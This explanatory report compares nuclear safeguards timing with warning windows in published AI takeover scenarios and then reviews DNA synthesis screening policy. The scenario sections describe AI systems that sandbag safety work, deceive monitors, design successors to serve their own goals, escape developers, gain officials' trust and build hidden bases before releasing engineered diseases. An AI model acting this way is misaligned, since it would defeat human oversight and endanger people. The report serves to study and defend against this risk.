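# How much warning slow physical steps would give of an AI catastrophe

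## What is a detection window, and how is it measured?

Researchers studying the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have published many scenarios in which an AI system, or people using one, kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control away from it. Much of the action happens inside computers, faster than any human can follow. But many of the scenarios also include physical steps, such as ordering biological materials, building a factory, shipping parts across an ocean or connecting a data centre to the power grid. These steps can take weeks, months or years, and outsiders can sometimes see them, which gives the rest of the world some chance to intervene. The size of that chance depends on a few quantities. This section defines them and draws on nuclear safeguards, an older field in which people have tried to quantify them since the 1970s.

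### Thinking time and making time

*Physical latency* is the time a step takes because matter must be made, moved or built, however good the planning. The rest of a project's time goes on working out what to do, such as designing, calculating, choosing suppliers and changing the plan after a failure. More intelligence, or more copies of it, can shrink this thinking time, in principle almost to nothing, but physical latency has a minimum. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, a container ship takes about two weeks to cross the Pacific, and yeast cells can divide only so fast.

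In practice the two are hard to separate. A good planner can run steps at the same time, pay for air freight, choose a faster-setting cement, or find a design that needs no concrete. Much of a project's recorded building time is spent waiting for permits, redoing mistakes, and leaving machines idle. So the recorded length of a past project usually overstates its physical latency, sometimes by a lot.

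### The window, and what institutions leave of it

The *first observable signal* is the earliest trace of a project that an outside party could in principle notice, such as an unusual order or a new building site. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe any more, and it may come well before any harm. The time between them is the *detection window*. Noticing, deciding and responding all use up part of that window, and whatever remains is *usable warning*:

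usable warning = (point of no return − first observable signal) − time to notice − time to decide − time to respond

In a hypothetical example, a group begins planning a dangerous project in month 0. In month 6 it places a large equipment order, the first sign outsiders could detect. The point of no return is month 18, so the detection window is 12 months. Analysts need five months to spot and understand the order, governments need two months to agree on a response, and carrying it out takes three. That leaves two months of usable warning.

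If the governments argue for five months instead of two, the sum becomes 12 − 5 − 5 − 3 = −1. The response then takes effect a month too late, even though the project is just as slow and visible as before.

The six months of planning before the order are not part of the window, so the total length of a project is the wrong figure to quote as warning. The window opens when there is a trace that someone could in principle detect, whether or not anybody is looking, so poor monitoring appears in the formula as a long time to notice. The point of no return is usually the most uncertain term. People may be able to date it only afterwards, if at all, and an estimate of usable warning can be no more certain than the guess about that date.

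### Why slowness alone does not help

How much warning a process gives depends on both how fast it happens and how easy it is to see. Building a house is slow and visible, so a neighbour who objects has months to do so. Dry rot under a floor is just as slow, but the owner may not discover it until a foot goes through the boards. A driver can see a tree falling across the road in a storm, but has perhaps a second to react. Password theft is both quick and invisible, and the victim finds out from a bank statement.

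Only the house gives usable warning. With the rot, the detection window may be years long, since anyone who lifts a board can find the damp wood, but nobody looks, so nearly all of the window has passed by the time someone notices. With the tree, the point of no return comes right after the signal, so the window is close to zero.

Hidden steps are easier to address than fast ones, because instruments can reveal a process but can't slow it down. A surveyor with a moisture meter, for example, can find rot years before the floor gives way. New monitoring therefore helps most at steps that are slow but currently hidden. At a fast step, people can improve only their response, which they would have to prepare in advance.

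### Timely detection of nuclear material

The idea is about as old as nuclear weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advisers to the US State Department wrote in March 1946, listed requirements for any system of international control over atomic energy, including danger signals that "flash early enough" for other nations to act, alone or together. The US Congress later wrote a version of this into law. Under *42 USC 2160*, when the government weighs certain requests to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, it must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion (taking material out of peaceful use), well before the material could become a bomb. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes a systematic dismantling of that standard from 1978 to 1996.

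The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, went furthest in quantifying the idea. Its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons set the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1980), an article in the agency's bulletin, explains how its staff and an expert advisory group quantified "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

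What counts as "timely" depends on *conversion time*, the time needed to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates it by assuming that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built all the non-nuclear parts. Because all the thinking and preparation are assumed to be finished, the estimate is close to the time the physical steps alone would take. It excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

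The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines *detection time*, the other half of the calculation, as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The advisory group recommended that detection time be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, and the agency derived its timeliness goals from that recommendation. The table compares the conversion times, which are the same in both editions, with the goals in the 2001 edition.

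| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as compounds, fresh mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

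Inspection intervals follow from the right-hand column. Each inspection covers the period since the previous one, so the longest a loss can go unnoticed is the gap between visits, provided that the inspectors catch it when they come. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about every month, and a stock of low-enriched uranium about once a year. The agency may allow longer gaps in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material. In 1980 it aimed for a detection probability of at least 90%, and it also limits the rate of false alarms.

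Critics have found the top row of the table odd. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepted 7–10 days as a reasonable estimate for metal but found it puzzling that the detection goal was a month. He considered both periods far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. Under the formula, if the window is 10 days and noticing takes up to 30, usable warning can be as low as minus 20 days, even before counting the time needed to decide on a response.

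On the IAEA's own figures, its monthly detection goal for metal is too slow to give usable warning. The real window is probably longer than the conversion time, though, because few states would have everything else ready. Safeguards agreements also aim at "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection", and the prospect of exposure within weeks may deter a government even if exposure would come too late to stop the first bomb.

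Inspectors also cannot meet a detection goal if they cannot get in. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stopped its inspections in Iran when Israel attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025. At the end of July, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and called verification overdue. In November 2026, seventeen months after the attack, the agency still had not been able to verify the stockpile, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

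### Breakout time

Public debate about Iran has mostly used a different measure, *breakout time*. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines it as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Breakout time depends on the number and efficiency of the country's centrifuges and, above all, on its stock of already enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work of getting to weapons grade, so a country with a stock at that level has already done most of the slow step.

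Negotiators treated breakout time as something they could lengthen. According to the association, Iran's was two to three months before the interim nuclear deal of 2013. The full agreement of 2015 capped enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges. Under those limits, breakout time would be at least one year for at least a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by June 2020 estimates ranged from three to six months. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 US military intelligence put breakout time at "probably less than one week".

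Building a weapon takes longer than making the material for it. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that before the June 2025 war US agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to build a weapon. Iran's detection window around that time was therefore either under a week or about nine months, depending on whether the point of no return was having the material or having a weapon.

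One reason to measure to the end of enrichment rather than to a finished weapon is that the later steps, though also slow, are easier for a state to hide and harder for outsiders to track, according to the Arms Control Association. Measuring to the finished weapon adds months to the window, but outsiders may see nothing during those months. The association also warns against reading too much into breakout time, the shorter figure, because it measures capacity and not intent. Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, but the association judged that Iran had not shifted towards building a bomb.

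### Where the analogy with AI is weak

The formula carries over to AI without change. Most of what lets the IAEA fill in its terms does not.

Every route to a nuclear weapon requires materials from a short list, so an inspector who can account for the plutonium and uranium has covered every route. Published AI catastrophe scenarios involve engineered diseases, robot factories and hidden computing sites, and some have no slow physical step at all. There is no agreed list of what to watch. Good monitoring of one route gives no warning about the others, so a long detection window for factories does not help if the danger comes from a laboratory.

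Signals are also harder to read with AI. The 1946 planners doubted that inspection could provide security while nations ran their own nuclear industries, so they wanted an international agency to own the dangerous parts. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a mine opened by anyone else under that rule a "red light", even without evidence of misuse. Most of the equipment in AI scenarios has lawful owners and everyday uses, so a purchase of laboratory machines or computer chips means very little until someone works out what it is for. The time this takes counts as time to notice.

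Safeguards also start with states declaring to the IAEA what they have and where. Inspectors then check these declarations. The agency began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole only in the 1990s, after undeclared programmes had come to light. Even after a declaration, inspectors may lack basic information. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, a day before the bombing began, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether the plant holds nuclear material. AI has no comparable treaty, so international inspectors would have no declared sites to start from.

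The IAEA's approach also assumes it is dealing with a government that can be shamed, sanctioned or bargained with. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that the concept of timely warning used for states does not carry over directly to terrorist groups. It would not carry over directly to an AI system acting on its own either. The response would have to be physical or technical, and the time to respond would depend on who could reach the machines.

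Finally, the nuclear figures have changed little since 1980. Three of the four conversion times in the table are the same, and the fourth has gone from about a year to 3–12 months. A similar table for AI scenarios would need repeated revision, because AI itself may be changing how long the physical work takes.

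## Which steps in the published scenarios are slow, and which can be seen?

Nuclear inspectors can start from a short list of materials and an estimate of how long each takes to turn into a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI research is a handful of scenarios that follow a catastrophe from beginning to end, in enough detail to identify the physical steps. Five of the best known are a dated forecast, a study, an essay, a short story and a book, all from between 2022 and 2025. Most were written to show that such a catastrophe could happen, or to test whether it could. They seldom include the point at which an outsider might have noticed something, so finding it takes some reconstruction.

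### A building boom after the last chance

The dated forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its safety team distrusts, and in mid-2030 an AI descended from that system kills humanity.

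Some very large construction happens early. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres the world has seen, and in 2026 it needs 6 gigawatts of power at peak. China starts a rival site at its Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026. Projects of this size are easy to see. But OpenBrain's competitors are building giant data centres too, for ordinary commercial reasons, so an outsider could not work out from the number of sites which system was going to turn against its developers.

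The first sign of that comes from inside the company. In September 2027 an older AI that monitors Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives hears the case for stopping and votes 6–4 to carry on.

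By November Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals, and by December Agent-5 is advising Cabinet officials and military leaders. The narrator calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

Most of the physical work is still to come. In 2028 the United States and China set aside special zones for factories, investors put in trillions of dollars, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Both countries also build new weapons while the rest of the world watches in horror. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a single, jointly designed one. The Americans change over their chips under international monitoring. The changeover goes as agreed, but the two AIs have secretly designed the new system to serve themselves. For about three months in 2030, factories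 and solar panels spread across prairies and ice caps, around the places where people live. Then the AI releases engineered diseases that spread unnoticed before they kill.

Construction is visible for two and a half years, from the start of 2028 to the middle of 2030, but it provides no usable warning because the point of no return has already passed. Outsiders get at most three months of usable warning, from the leak in October 2027 to the end of December. An inspector with access to OpenBrain's test results would have had about a month more.

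Even three months might have been enough. The story's other ending starts from the same leak and the same committee, but OpenBrain returns to a more transparent system and a small group of humans stays in control. In the race ending, the officials hear the warning explained and still choose badly, so more time to watch the factories wouldn't have helped them.

### RAND's attempt to rule extinction out

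The study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025), comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The case for the hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for any available tool to kill them all. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They then examined three hazards.

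The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed countries. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and could not rule it out.

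The third hazard, the deliberate manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The report calls it a "true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in bringing it about. Vermeer puts the necessary amount at a few hundred million tonnes, which is less than the world's annual plastic production but would still require a major industry. An AI would have to orchestrate this production while evading international monitoring.

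From these cases the team drew up four things an AI would need, and concluded that without all four the attempt would fail:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or the plants that make chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain its machines.

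The requirement to hide bears most directly on warning, because hiding would matter little if the AI could finish its project in an afternoon. For the greenhouse gases, according to the report, the AI would have to hide not only its intent and actions but also their effects. A government that never found the factories might still detect the gases they had released.

The last item on the list is probably the slowest to acquire. The report argues that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would first need machines able to run the power stations and repair the computers, and building those machines takes factories. An AI that didn't care what happened to it afterwards, or a group of people using an AI, could cause an enormous catastrophe without these machines or factories, but would be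 unlikely to kill everyone.

That difference matters because warning time looks longer when it is measured up to extinction. By RAND's standard, even the death of several billion people would count as a warning sign. Iran's breakout time raised the same problem of choosing an endpoint. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that people could lose control long before humanity came close to extinction.

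Vermeer argues against using these findings to justify halting AI development. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever went wrong. RAND has since moved further towards monitoring. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a series of exercises about very capable AI, proposes that the US government prepare by tracking how the technology spreads, watching for biological threats and setting up early warning systems.

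### An "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drops the assumption that the AI is much cleverer than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run the AI for

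10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that makes several hundred million workers, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

This workforce appears without any new construction. The company completed the slow step, building the data centre, before the AI existed, much as a country can do the slow part of making a bomb in advance by stockpiling enriched uranium. Someone watching for building sites would see no change in the week that the number of AIs went from one to several hundred million.

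People can switch off the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky imagines the AIs seeking an "AI headquarters", one or more properties where they can run servers and factories, do research, and make robots and weapons without the risk of being shut down. Human allies would acquire these properties. The AIs would then earn money, buy more computing power and build more factories until they could defeat everyone else. Sellers, power companies and neighbours would each see part of this, but humans would officially own the properties, and Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond.

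The essay gives no duration for any of these steps and no date for the point of no return, but it implies where that point lies. Early on, humans could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. Later, the headquarters has enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. By then it would be clear that the AIs there wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but the full scale of the threat might not be clear. In this scenario, governments could spend most of the time they had to act arguing about how serious the threat was.

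Karnofsky expects some warning signs, including scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but he doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions. There are signs before these too, but people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to act together and win.

He also considers a world that deliberately limits human-level AI to a small part of its computing power. A single AI that escaped there could copy itself onto the many machines available to rent. Other people would already have done the physical preparation by building data centres for other purposes.

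### A two-year story and a book

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, an AI first escapes its developers' control inside their own data centre. A US-China war and engineered disease come later. As in the race ending, hardly anyone sees the loss of control that comes before the violent and visible events.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a scenario meant as an illustration, not a prediction. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gathers money, computers and human helpers. An engineered disease then leaves the world desperate for treatments, so people give AI more computing power and robots to find them. The physical build-up happens in the open, with public support, because everyone thinks it is for medicine. The final stage relies on molecular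 machinery whose feasibility scientists dispute.

### The steps side by side

The table covers the forecast, the RAND study as its lead author describes it, and Karnofsky's essay. The authors seldom say who would observe a step, so the fourth column is partly inference.

| Scenario | Physical step | Duration | Who could see it | Position relative to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Building giant data centres | Unstated | Suppliers, power companies, neighbours | Before |
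| *AI 2027* | Building factory zones and robots | About a year | Everyone | After |
| *AI 2027* | Making new weapons | "A few months", as the AI promises | Other governments | After |
| *AI 2027* | Changing over the chips | Unstated | International monitors | After |
| *AI 2027* | Spreading factories around human settlements | About three months | Everyone | After |
| *AI 2027* | Making the diseases | Unstated | Nobody mentioned | After |
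| *AI 2027* | Silent spread of the diseases | Unstated | Nobody, until people die | After |
| Vermeer | Making and releasing pathogens | Unstated | Suppliers, health authorities | Unstated |
| Vermeer | Reaching isolated survivors | Unstated | The survivors | Before extinction, after the catastrophe |
| Vermeer | Making greenhouse gases | Unstated | International monitors | Unstated |
| Karnofsky | Acquiring property and servers | Unstated | Sellers, power companies | Before |
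| Karnofsky | Building factories, robots and weapons | Unstated | Suppliers, neighbours, authorities | Point passes during this step |

Only three of the twelve steps in the table have a duration, and all three come from one scenario and fall after its point of no return. The table gives no durations for the steps where a warning could still change something. Those have to come from other evidence, such as how long laboratories, factories and data centres have taken in practice.

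The ingredients vary less across the accounts than the timings do. An engineered disease appears in all five, though for Karnofsky it is one option among several. Every account in which the AI acts for itself includes large numbers of computers. Robots or automated factories appear in the forecast, the essay and the book, and RAND lists something like them as a condition of extinction. In the short summary of AI 2027, the AI releases its bioweapon only once it has enough robots.

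The computers and factories are large and use a lot of power, so they are easy to see, but they are hard to interpret. The work on diseases would alarm anyone who recognised it, but it is harder to see, and the scenarios give almost no detail about where it happens or who might come across it.

Human helpers also recur in these scenarios, and they could reveal what is happening, though they aren't a physical step. The public first learns of Agent-4 when an employee discloses a memo. At that point, satellites and power meters would have shown only a prosperous AI company. Under RAND's third requirement, and with Karnofsky's human allies, an AI depends on people who might change their minds.

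### What the order of events depends on

The most important assumption in the race ending is whether the dangerous AI or the factories come first. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect AI to advance slowly because better AI needs more computing power, and automating the economy needs factories and permits. If both constraints hold, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again. This cycle takes decades, and the factories are built before superintelligence arrives.

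Alexander and his co-authors think the first brake is weak because smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. Most of the AI researchers they asked said their work would go somewhat faster with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. They compound such gains and arrive at superintelligence in about a year, inside existing data centres and with little change in the outside world.

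The amount of warning that factories could give depends partly on a question about software. If the sceptics are right, robot factories and chip plants will go up while people are still in charge, and they would be among the best warning signs. They would appear too late to matter if Alexander is right. A survey of researchers' guesses is thin support for a one-year takeoff. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a year could become as little as ten weeks or as much as five years.

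The speed of the factories matters little to the amount of warning. AI 2027 compares them with American industry in the Second World War, when the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run and three years later it was finishing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AIs could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical of that. If it took the full three years, the zones would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2030 instead of 2028, and the final attack would presumably come later too. But the last real chance to stop it would still be December 2027, so the extra two years would not give people any more time to act.

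Moving the point of no return would change far more. According to *AI 2027*, humans could probably still have shut down Agent-5 in December 2027. They lose that ability gradually, since human workers help to build the factories throughout 2028, and a strike or a power cut would presumably have set the AI back. But by then nobody in authority is willing to order a shutdown, because the AI has won their trust and the monitoring no longer works. If one capable government had stayed suspicious for another year, the factory zones would have appeared before the point of no return.

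AI 2027 argues that its story would work even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already wanted to believe in it and were afraid of falling behind China. The timeline depends more on this political claim than on any assumption about concrete or machine tools.

Other people doubt that the physical steps could work at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, includes the optimistic argument that near-future AI can't survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, so a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI and leave some humans alive. This agrees with RAND's finding about maintainers and is a good argument against quick extinction. It is much less reassuring about a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, or about an AI that keeps people working for it. The paper also includes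 the argument that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI. That might limit how far factories could spread, but the deaths in these scenarios come mostly from disease, which doesn't need those resources.

None of the five accounts can settle how likely any of this is, because adding vivid steps to a story doesn't make it more probable. Vermeer reports that forecasters have often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments take aggressive action soon. These estimates differ because people disagree about what advanced AI would be like and how governments would respond, and comparing construction schedules won't resolve those disagreements.

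The published scenarios may also over-represent gradual catastrophes, which give writers more steps to describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussion of sudden loss of control tends to produce fewer concrete scenarios and risk models. Its own diagram of such a case has very few stages: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. The paper puts most of the safeguards before the first stage, while developers can still halt their work. If writers do favour slow catastrophes, counting the slow steps in their scenarios will overstate how easy the danger is to see coming.

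## Could dangerous biological work be noticed before anything is released?

The scenarios include little about who might notice work on an engineered disease. Real biological work usually gives other people some sign of it, because laboratories buy materials, take deliveries, hire staff and need permits. For about twenty years, governments and companies have focused on one of these signs, orders for synthetic DNA or RNA. Their warning before a release would depend largely on how well suppliers check those orders and how much work is done without ordering from a supplier that checks.

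### Which stages leave records

Policy documents describe the work in broad stages: design, ordering, delivery, laboratory work and testing. The table lists who might hold a record of each stage. The last column is partly inference, because most of these records are kept for other purposes.

| Stage | Who may hold a record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI companies, makers of design software | What users asked for |
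| Ordering | DNA suppliers, resellers, makers of synthesis machines | The sequence, the customer, the stated purpose |
| Delivery | Suppliers, shippers, export-licensing offices | Where the material went |
| Laboratory work | Safety officers, funders, contract and cloud laboratories | Approvals, permits, the work itself |
| Testing | The same people, where outsiders are involved at all | Whether the work matches its stated purpose |

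Design happens on computers, so usually the only outsiders who could notice it are the companies that supply the software. The activity they see is hard to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got past the biological safeguards on its AI models, but it did not say that the scientists meant any harm. A July 2026 US policy on high-risk biological research also does not cover purely computational work unless a country or organisation of concern is involved.

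A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. They also have to find out whether it works, and the Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may turn out not to be viable. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) treat synthesis, the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material, as the main place to intercept misuse. They cite Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, which compared more than 200 other physical chokepoints and became more committed to this one.

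These documents cover records and don't give durations, so biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's table of conversion times. But a supplier sees an order before the laboratory has the material, and can refuse to send it if there are doubts. The time to respond in the formula for usable warning is then close to zero. At any later stage, someone would have to find the laboratory and stop the people in it.

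### How a supplier checks an order

In *synthesis screening*, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. The practice grew out of a series of embarrassing incidents, including one in 2006 in which a commercial supplier sold a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA without adequate vetting. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe this history as a progression of reactive steps.

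Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A matching order may be harmless, because pathogens also carry ordinary genes for metabolism, and people who study diseases or develop vaccines have good reasons to order pathogen sequences. Some screening tools therefore sort matches by level of concern, and one uses five levels, but the levels differ between tools and countries.

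The supplier also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024, issued by the US government, the UK government, the IGSC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If an order includes a sequence of concern, the supplier should also establish that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for that sequence.

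Checking a new customer who places an ordinary order can mean comparing the name with government watchlists, seeing whether the email address belongs to the stated institution, and looking up the delivery address on a map. An order for a sequence of concern calls for further checks, such as a video call or a review of an identity document, past publications, a grant or a permit.

Checking customers is harder than it sounds. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and different people can have the same name. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that in some sub-Saharan African countries, genuine scientists at well-known universities often write from private email accounts. Strict rules would turn away many of these scientists, but relaxing the rules to let them through would make the check nearly meaningless.

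When the software flags an order, a person usually has to decide how to handle it. Suppliers ask what the material is for, and customers often write just "research purposes". A fuller answer may not help much, because flagged sequences are hard to judge and an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge a set of them and gained new respect for the people who do it professionally. A signature from the customer's biosafety officer would settle many cases, but some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. AI may help check customers. Carter and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which leading models, with access to publication and sanctions databases, did this as accurately as human experts at about a tenth of the cost.

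If a supplier refuses an order but doesn't report it, nobody else learns of the attempt. A report can warn the authorities, who may be able to find out what else the customer has been doing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio say they want better channels for passing such warnings to law enforcement and see them as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals.

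### Why old orders matter

Unlike the other checks, records can help investigators follow up on a suspicion after it arises. Suppose a laboratory makes several purchases over a year, none of which would look worrying on its own. The suppliers reasonably raise no alarm, given what each of them knows. If a colleague later reports something odd, investigators who can compare the purchases may be able to determine what the work was for and who else took part.

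In June 2026 a large group of scientists, executives and former officials made this argument in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank. They want suppliers to record orders and sequence data so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check, even if none of the sequences would have raised concern on its own. They also expect that knowing purchases can be traced will deter some people, much as safeguards inspectors hope the risk of early discovery will deter governments.

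A stored record gives no warning until someone has a reason to look at it. The first observable signal may have been in a supplier's files for months, and those months count toward the time it takes to notice. If the reason to look is an outbreak, the record helps only to find the culprit and perhaps to prevent a second attack.

Comparing orders as they arrive would be much better. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have suppliers submit information about potentially worrying orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and can spot related orders placed with different companies. Connections that are now discovered during an investigation could then be found before the last order ships.

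### The US policy of November 2026

Until recently, American suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed its rules. The first requirement listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary (2025) was that suppliers attest to their compliance, either in a public statement or directly to the customer and funder.

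The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026 with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Under it, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers in compliance.

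To qualify, a supplier must send every order above a short minimum length through a verified screening service. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, will do much of the work. It will write the standards, verify screening services against them, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that decides what belongs on it. It will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an attacker would. This is a real change from self-attestation, under which a supplier may believe its checks work only because it has never received a difficult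 order.

The penalties mainly affect people who depend on federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomes the policy but considers it too narrow. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

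The policy will have taken 29 months to go from order to full effect, even though it had industry support and a working predecessor. President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework in May 2025, with a 90-day deadline that the White House missed by 15 months. The requirements now phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. If AI is lowering the barriers to dangerous work as quickly as some people fear, how long governments take to set up a warning system may matter more than how fast the system works once it is running.

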